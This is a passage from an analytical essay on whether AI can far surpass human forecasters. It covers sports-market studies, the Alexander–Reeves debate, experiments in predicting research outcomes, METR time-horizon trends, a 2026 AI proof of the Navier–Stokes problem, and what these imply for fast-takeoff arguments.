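3. In many other tasks, chance causes most of the error, and people already do about as well as anyone could.
4. So there are few real tasks at which AI will leave people far behind.

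Their two examples of the third step are forecasting and persuasion. If they are right, AI should also be much easier to control, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the people supervising it with AI's help.

In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor traced his scepticism to his doctoral research on how poorly AI predicts social outcomes. He and Narayanan had found serious flaws in models for predicting civil wars. That work gave them good reason to distrust impressive results, but it came before AI systems that could read the news and reason about it.

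Their prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans is harder to test than it looks, because it applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) covers AI's first victory in the Metaculus Cup, but that victory doesn't refute the prediction, because the people in the Cup compete as individuals. The contest between ten professionals and ten bots is a closer test, and Wilson reports that it ended in a statistical tie.

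The result also depends on what counts as a simple tool. A spreadsheet presumably does. But if the team can use an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never do worse, so the prediction can't fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. A fair test in forecasting would have to exclude tools that the team could simply defer to.

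Narayanan and Kapoor admit a further difficulty with calibration. A team is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Suppose a team says 90% for events that really have an 80% chance. A program that knows nothing about politics could lower every such forecast to 80% and improve the team's Brier score by 0.01. They say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses like this one.

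Neither author seems to have responded publicly to the 2026 contests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argued that the two authors' view of AI remains correct unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. So he doesn't treat limits on prediction as ruling out an intelligence explosion.

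### Football, baseball and films

In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) measured how much prediction markets improve on very simple methods. They examined more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

The football model uses only three numbers. It starts from 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance. The film model uses the number of cinema screens and web searches for each film. The table compares these models with betting markets and with an even cruder method that ignores which teams are playing or which film it is.

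| Method | Typical error in the football winning margin | Typical error in film takings |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast every time | 14.5 points | a factor of 6.7 |
| Simple model | 13.7 points | a factor of 2.0 |
| Market | 13.3 points | a factor of 1.9 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football, and 6% smaller for films on the logarithmic scale that Goel and colleagues used. For baseball, their errors were the same to two decimal places. An average of predictions from football fans in an online contest came within 1% of the market.

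A small gap between two methods doesn't show that either is close to the limit, just as two evenly matched chess players can both be beginners. But Goel and colleagues also tried to improve the football market's forecasts by correcting for which teams were playing, and found no improvement. That makes it less likely that the forecasts left out something obvious, though they could still have left out something subtle.

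The Las Vegas football market was also well calibrated, so an AI couldn't gain much by correcting the market's overconfidence or underconfidence. It would have to distinguish between games that the market treats as alike. Suppose the market gives the home team a 60% chance in each of a hundred games, but the true chance is 50% in half of them and 70% in the other half. An AI that could tell the two groups apart would lower the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.23.

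Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied its lesson to AI sixteen years later in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He argues that most things people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. For example, a simple rule might give the better team a 60% chance of winning, and he thinks even a superintelligence couldn't do much better. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting.

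In a footnote, however, he allows that his argument may not hold for an actual superintelligence, since he is writing about the next couple of years. He would not need this exception if the remaining error were irreducible. His argument is therefore better suited to forecasting near-term AI than to ruling out what a fast takeoff might produce.

In a blog post also called *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) accepted that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields, or that small differences might matter. He warned against paying too much attention to rank. At the 2008 Olympics, Usain Bolt became world-famous for a race in which the last finisher was about a third of a second behind him. An AI could likewise win every forecasting contest while being only slightly more accurate than the people it beat.

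### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answers Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters rather than level off near them. His main objection is that sport is a poor guide to everything else, because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched.

He also thinks the 3% figure understates how much the football market improves forecasts. Knowing which teams are playing and how well they have done lately cuts the error by 0.8 points, and the market cuts it by another 0.4, half as much. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points in the game score.) For films, the comparison is less favorable to the market. The simple model removes 1.21 units of error on the logarithmic scale, and the market removes only another 0.04.

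Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. When they looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, about 37% of the total, the market's lead over the simple model was still small. They also cited studies in which corrected opinion polls did better than an election market and statistical models beat political experts. Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters have done so much better in world affairs than in sport.

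He measures this by comparing their Brier scores with the score from always saying 50%. In football, the market's score is better by about 0.04. On Metaculus, where many questions are about world affairs, professional forecasters' score is better by 0.13. They have already removed about three times as much error as the sports results would suggest is possible.

This shows that world affairs are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that forecasters still make many avoidable errors. Suppose 54% of the questions are nearly certain, like whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and the rest are coin tosses. A forecaster who says 1% for the first kind and 50% for the second improves on constant guessing by 0.13, and nobody can do better. The same gain could come from questions on which people still make large mistakes. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know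 which questions the professionals got wrong and whether anyone could have known better.

Some questions probably leave more room to improve on the best human forecasters. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may already be nearly settled by facts about AI and economics that nobody understands well enough. If so, greater intelligence could improve forecasts a lot even decades ahead, which would be an exception to Barak and Edelman's rule about long horizons. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2050, however.

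Forecasts of AI progress offer a quicker check. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, they could have done better by adjusting for it.

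### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate how good the best possible forecaster could be. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which the average person gets about 0, a professional forecaster about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He gives 40 to 50 to Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far AI might go:

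1. AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in the study by Goel and colleagues. This gives a score of 56.
2. AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals. This gives 65.
3. People are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect chess. This gives about 85.

For the third anchor, he measures the gap in pawns. When computers first overtook the world champion, starting one pawn down would have made them lose. By 2026, the best programs could give up about 2.4 pawns and still compete on even terms, which he rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

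To make the scores easier to picture, Alexander imagines a prediction market at 50% on an event that will in fact happen. On average, the three AIs would say 54%, 56% and 62%. These figures look tiny, partly because they are averages. An AI that gives 64% to half of such events and 36% to the other half, and is right about the chances each time, will have said 54% on average for the events that happen:

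$$0.64 \times 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.36 \approx 0.54$$

The squares appear because 64% of the events that happen come from the group it rated at 64%, and 36% from the other group. The table applies the same reasoning to all three anchors. A forecaster who copied the market would have a Brier score of 0.25 on these questions.

| Anchor | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | One way to produce that average | Brier score |
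|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess champion to perfect play | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Even the improvement at the lowest anchor would be worth a lot to a trader. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and costs 50 cents, an AI that correctly estimates the chance at 64% can expect a 28% profit before fees. Other traders would soon move the price, so the AI couldn't do this with unlimited amounts of money.

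These are very rough estimates. Alexander says he guessed some of the reference points with "napkin-math" and relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. His scale is also logarithmic, so ten points don't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on it. The first reference point is at least consistent with what Goel and colleagues found, since a fall in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 cuts the typical error by about 4%, which is within their 3–6% range.

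The other two anchors depend heavily on how good Samotsvety is. The team's score of 50 comes from its own record of its successes, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and one reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. With a score of 50, the team leads the professionals by 15 points, and the second anchor is 50 + 15 = 65. With 40, the lead is only 5 points, and the second anchor falls to 45. The third anchor would fall from about 85 to about 50 if one adds three times the lead to the professionals' score, or about 55 if one adds it to Samotsvety's. All three anchors would then be at or below about 56.

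The deeper problem with the chess anchor is that it assumes a forecaster's error is about as avoidable as a chess player's. A chess position has no irreducible error, so a champion's mistakes are all avoidable in principle. Nobody knows how much of a forecaster's error is avoidable, and that is much of what the estimate is meant to find out. The first two anchors don't establish a limit either, because they give only the size of one past advance. The next advance could be smaller, or several more could follow.

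Brier scores also leave out part of what a better AI forecaster might do. Alexander thinks it could spot a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, just as few people were asking about a coronavirus pandemic before 2020. Contest organisers choose the questions, so a forecaster gets no credit for noticing what they missed.

### Records that keep falling

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a more general reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander belongs to the team that wrote it, so it isn't independent of his own essay. The group agrees that forecasting has some irreducible error but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It argues that people differ enormously in skill, and that the best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred. It also thinks there is no particular reason to expect that evolution produced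 the best possible Brier scores.

Forecasting has also improved in recent decades. The AI Futures Project suggests that someone looking for the limit of forecasting ability would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. Each guess would have been too low. Narayanan and Kapoor now place the limit at teams with simple tools, which is also the best that people can currently do.

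This is a good reason to doubt that the current record is exactly the limit. But forecasters can also keep breaking records when they are close to the limit. Suppose the best forecasters start 0.16 above the irreducible error, and each advance removes half of the remaining gap. After three advances, the gap is 0.02. Later advances would still set records, but all of them together could reduce the error by only another 0.02, as much as the third advance did alone.

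The AI Futures Project accepts that the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much" and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. The two sides are closer on forecasting than on AI in general. Reeves expects AI to be slightly superhuman, and Alexander's lowest anchor is a fairly small gain. An AI that lowered Brier scores by 0.02 would fit both views, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say it hadn't "meaningfully" outperformed people. The 2026 contests were too close to settle the disagreement.

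### What forecasting can show about other skills

Narayanan and Kapoor list forecasting among many tasks where people are near the limit. Someone who accepts this might take a plateau in forecasting as a sign that AI will also stall near the human level in research, strategy and persuasion, while a skeptic might conclude from superhuman forecasts that AI will soon surpass people at everything.

Reeves rejects the first inference even though he expects the plateau. He compares it to arguing that superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He thinks that chess, mathematics and programming show what will happen in most fields, and that forecasting is the exception. He is more willing to treat persuasion as a meaningful test.

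AI could stop improving at forecasting for at least two reasons. It might have reached the irreducible error, a limit set by the questions themselves. Or its methods might have trouble surpassing the people whose writing it learned from, a problem that could affect many other skills. The second explanation became harder to believe in 2026, when AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It is still possible, because AI gets much less practice at forecasting than at mathematics.

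A plateau would therefore be weak evidence about other skills. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will stall near the best humans at most difficult tasks. If that view is right, forecasting will certainly level off. If it is wrong, she thinks there is still a 60% chance that forecasting will level off, because the world is so unpredictable. Seeing a plateau should then raise her 20% to

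$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 29\%$$

If AI instead became far better than people at forecasting, she would have to give up the view as she stated it. Forecasts that were clearly superhuman would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than a plateau would be for them, especially since even their opponents consider forecasting one of the pair's best examples.

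A plateau in forecasting accuracy would be even weaker evidence against the growth part of fast-takeoff arguments, which doesn't depend on forecasting events. It would matter more to an argument in which AI gains power by predicting political events far ahead.

Superhuman forecasts would only modestly support the case for fast takeoff. They would remove one objection to it and make an AI more useful as an investor or adviser, but they wouldn't show that AI research was speeding up. Chess programs have been superhuman since the 1990s without improving anything except chess, and a forecasting system could be just as specialised.

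These forecasts might not be good enough for an ambitious plan either. Suppose a plan works only if the AI correctly predicts ten separate events in a row, each with a market probability of 50%. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. An AI that was right 64% of the time, Alexander's lowest anchor, would succeed about 1% of the time, and one at his highest anchor would succeed about 5% of the time. A sensible AI would look for a plan that depended on fewer uncertain events.

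A plateau in research foresight would be much more serious for fast takeoff, but forecasting contests can't tell us whether to expect one.

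## Predicting research results: experiments and the record of 2026

A more direct test of research foresight than a forecasting contest is to describe ideas that someone has already tried and ask people or AI systems which one worked. Several groups have done this since 2024. The events of 2026 provide another kind of evidence, because AI systems produced major research results that year and some details of how they did it are public.

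### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and the task was to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs.

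They also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models, five for each of five topics. These experts had written 18.6 papers on average, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They judged 45 of the pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority view of the five experts counted as the human answer.

| Forecaster | Correct on the experts' 45 pairs | Correct on all 1,585 pairs |
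|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with related papers | 64.4% | 77.0% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 with related papers | – | 51.9% |
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | – |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | – |

The AI got only seven more pairs right than the experts did, 29 against 22. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The AI's 77% on the full set is far too high to be luck, but no experts answered those pairs.

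The experts did no better than a coin toss. Even the 60% in the last row is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

AI researchers may still be good at predicting results in their own work. Someone who has spent months on a problem knows much more about it than someone who has spent nine minutes reading a summary, and can also reject hopeless ideas that would never appear in a conference paper. But if experts are this bad at ranking plausible ideas, much of the progress in AI has presumably come from trying them out. An AI that predicted no better could make progress the same way, as long as it could run the experiments.

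A lab that could test only one idea from each pair would pick the better one 77% of the time with the trained model's help, and 50% of the time by guessing. That would save a lot of work, but the lab would still have to run the experiments.

### Whether the answers leaked

As in backtests of event forecasting, a model may already have read the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues built each test pair with at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The search tool returned only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out any results.

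Several tests suggest that the model didn't rely mainly on superficial clues. Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could score well by always picking the newer idea, but this one was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous lab to the losing idea also had little effect on its choices. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest 289 other possible clues, such as more advanced mathematics. For 255 of them, the system still got at least 62% of pairs right when the clue pointed to the wrong idea.

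Unpublished ideas offer better protection against leaks. Wen and colleagues had access to 35 ideas that other researchers had implemented for an earlier study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. These gave 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method would have scored well too.

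In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training on most of these, a small model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of the test pairs right. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, got 61.1%.

The main test pairs in this study came from the same years as the training pairs, so the small model may already have been trained on some of the papers. Mule and colleagues therefore tested it on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, using papers from 2024 or later. They report that its skill carried over to these pairs and to a set from Wen and colleagues. However, the small model came out in 2025, so its training data may still have included some of these papers.

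The best-known earlier test is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) presented in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each case pairs the real abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version that has a changed result, such as "increases" instead of "decreases". *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a part of the test in which 171 experts each judged three of 100 cases. Language models did clearly better than the experts.

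Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easy, since even a small model gets more than 80% right after some training. Both versions of each abstract give the same background and methods, so the reader only has to recognise which result fits them. The abstracts also date from 2023, so models with later training data may have seen the real ones. BrainBench is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could choose good research projects than the tests with pairs of ideas are.

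### Practice and general ability

GPT-5 is generally far more capable than a model with 8 billion parameters, but it did much worse at choosing between ideas. In this task, training on thousands of past results mattered more than general ability.

General ability probably matters too. When Wen and colleagues gave the older GPT-3.5 Turbo the same training as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and because it knew about more recent research. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021.)

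*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger jump between generations. Models were asked to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.07 with the actual results. GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. This is only one experiment, and models might do much worse on others.

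AI companies could give their models far more practice than the models in these studies got. A large company has records of thousands of its own experiments, including the failures that rarely appear in papers. Training on these records might quickly make an AI better at predicting research results without making it any better at forecasting elections.

Choosing between two finished ideas is only part of what researchers call taste. Taste also includes thinking of ideas and deciding which problems are worth working on, and there is less evidence that AI does these well.

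### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

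Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. With a time horizon of one hour, it has a 50% chance of failing each hour. With a time horizon of 27 hours, the chance is about 2.5%. The longer time horizon could have come from making better choices, which takes foresight, or from noticing bad choices sooner and trying something else.

Other researchers have checked these estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes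 to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Among longer tasks, difficulty rises more steadily with length, so the recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

AI may do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks the gap exists because real work is far messier than a benchmark.

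METR also included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is much more like setting a research direction than choosing between two finished ideas is, because the model has to work out what is worth measuring.

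Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows a similar pattern. Most of the measures on which it found faster progress test programming or mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, so AI companies can train models by letting them try many answers and rewarding the correct ones. Progress may not have sped up in the same way where checking is harder, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

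### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows what AI can do when checking its work takes little effort. The equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, using an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof.

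The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of the work in his blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). He reports that the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, so it didn't need to predict which one the model could solve. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that the whole effort would have cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a company that can spend that much in a week can afford to fail at most of the problems it tries.

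OpenAI also had a hint, because it started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Such rumours suggest that a solution can be found with current methods, which is one of the hardest things to know in advance. OpenAI later realised that the rumours were about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, before making a breakthrough in August.

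OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see this work and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. If so, the agents may have needed less foresight than the result suggests.

Even so, the agents can't have found the proof by trying things at random. If a proof involves 20 major decisions with ten reasonable options each, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and the agents sent only a few million messages. They must have been able to judge which approaches were promising. But the published totals measure effort and don't include how many approaches the agents abandoned, so we can't tell from them whether this judgement was better than a good mathematician's.

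Using many agents can make up for a lot of mediocre judgement if their work is easy to check. Suppose each agent works independently and has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. With 10,000 agents, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. This helps only if someone can pick out the correct proof. OpenAI used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours.

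In many other kinds of research, checking an idea takes much more time or computing power. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used took 103 hours each to implement. At that rate, implementing 10,000 ideas would take more than 500 years of full-time work. AI agents can write the code much faster than people, but the experiments also need chips, sometimes many. So although the Navier–Stokes result shows how far AI can get with many attempts, a lab couldn't use that approach to choose among 10,000 ways of training its next large model.

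### What forecasters missed

Forecasters didn't expect this. In the summer, they had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI progress. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem.

People who study AI progress full-time were also surprised when METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (range about 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

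These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because they aren't independent. If AI progress happened to be unusually fast in 2026, forecasters would have been wrong about mathematics, software and research speed together. We are also more likely to hear about forecasts that failed badly than about ones that turned out roughly right.

Forecasters can also be wrong when they conclude that an earlier forecast was mistaken. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January prediction, though METR had changed the tasks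 by then.

Some forecasts may have been too high. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, implied time horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured inside their companies. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI could do on problems with checkable answers, and some seem to have overestimated what it could do in ordinary work.

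AI companies made all this progress in a year when hardly anyone predicted it well. An engineer improving a training method needs to know whether it works, and she can test that without predicting whether the resulting model will solve a famous problem by December. Better forecasts of AI progress would be more useful for decisions that take years to pay off, such as how many data centres to build.

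### Research ability and event forecasting

In 2026, AI solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but it only matched the best people at forecasting events. AI can therefore achieve superhuman results in at least one field of research without clearly superhuman event forecasting. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, while the systems that matched superforecasters came from other companies.

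This doesn't show that research ability is growing much faster than forecasting ability, because a time horizon can keep doubling while a Brier score can't fall below the irreducible error. Suppose that error is 0.15 and an AI starts with a score of 0.20. If its avoidable error halves every 3.6 months, as quickly as time horizons double, its score will be about 0.155 after a year. That is an improvement of less than a quarter, even though the AI will have removed nine-tenths of its avoidable error.

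The two abilities have also improved together, probably for some of the same reasons. De Neufville sees the capacity for detailed analysis as AI's main advantage in forecasting, and that capacity also helps in research. He thinks AI forecasters are still well short of their limit, partly because of simple faults such as being unable to read some web pages.

Because both abilities improved together, we can't tell from the record of 2026 what would have happened if forecasting had stayed poor. Perhaps the general reasoning that lets an AI find a difficult proof always makes it a decent forecaster too. In that case, a very able AI researcher would normally be good at forecasting events, even if its research never used that skill.

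Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A proof doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and it doesn't need a laboratory or a large training run. Research that depends on slow experiments might require much better foresight.

### How far the acceleration has gone

AI did not complete a fast takeoff in 2026, however fast it improved. It was far better than people at some research tasks and worse at others, and people still did part of the work at AI companies. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, after METR's study of Anthropic, he finds it much more likely that AI will take over all AI research sooner than expected. He finds it only moderately more likely than before that progress will then keep speeding up until AI reaches superintelligence.

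Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. More capable AI does more of the work of research.
2. More of this work adds up to more research effort overall, if there are enough chips for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

He thinks the evidence for the first link is much stronger than it used to be, because a moderate improvement in AI greatly increased how much research work it could do. The third link also looks somewhat stronger, since progress has sped up partly because improvements became easier to find.

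The evidence has changed least for the second link. AI research became about twice as fast without running short of chips, and Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks. But a shortage of chips could still slow research later, especially if some new methods show their value only in larger training runs. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

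None of Davidson's three links involves forecasting events. As in the growth models, research foresight matters mainly in the second link, where a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments. If that shortage arrives, the weak results on METR's judgement tasks will matter much more than they did in 2026.
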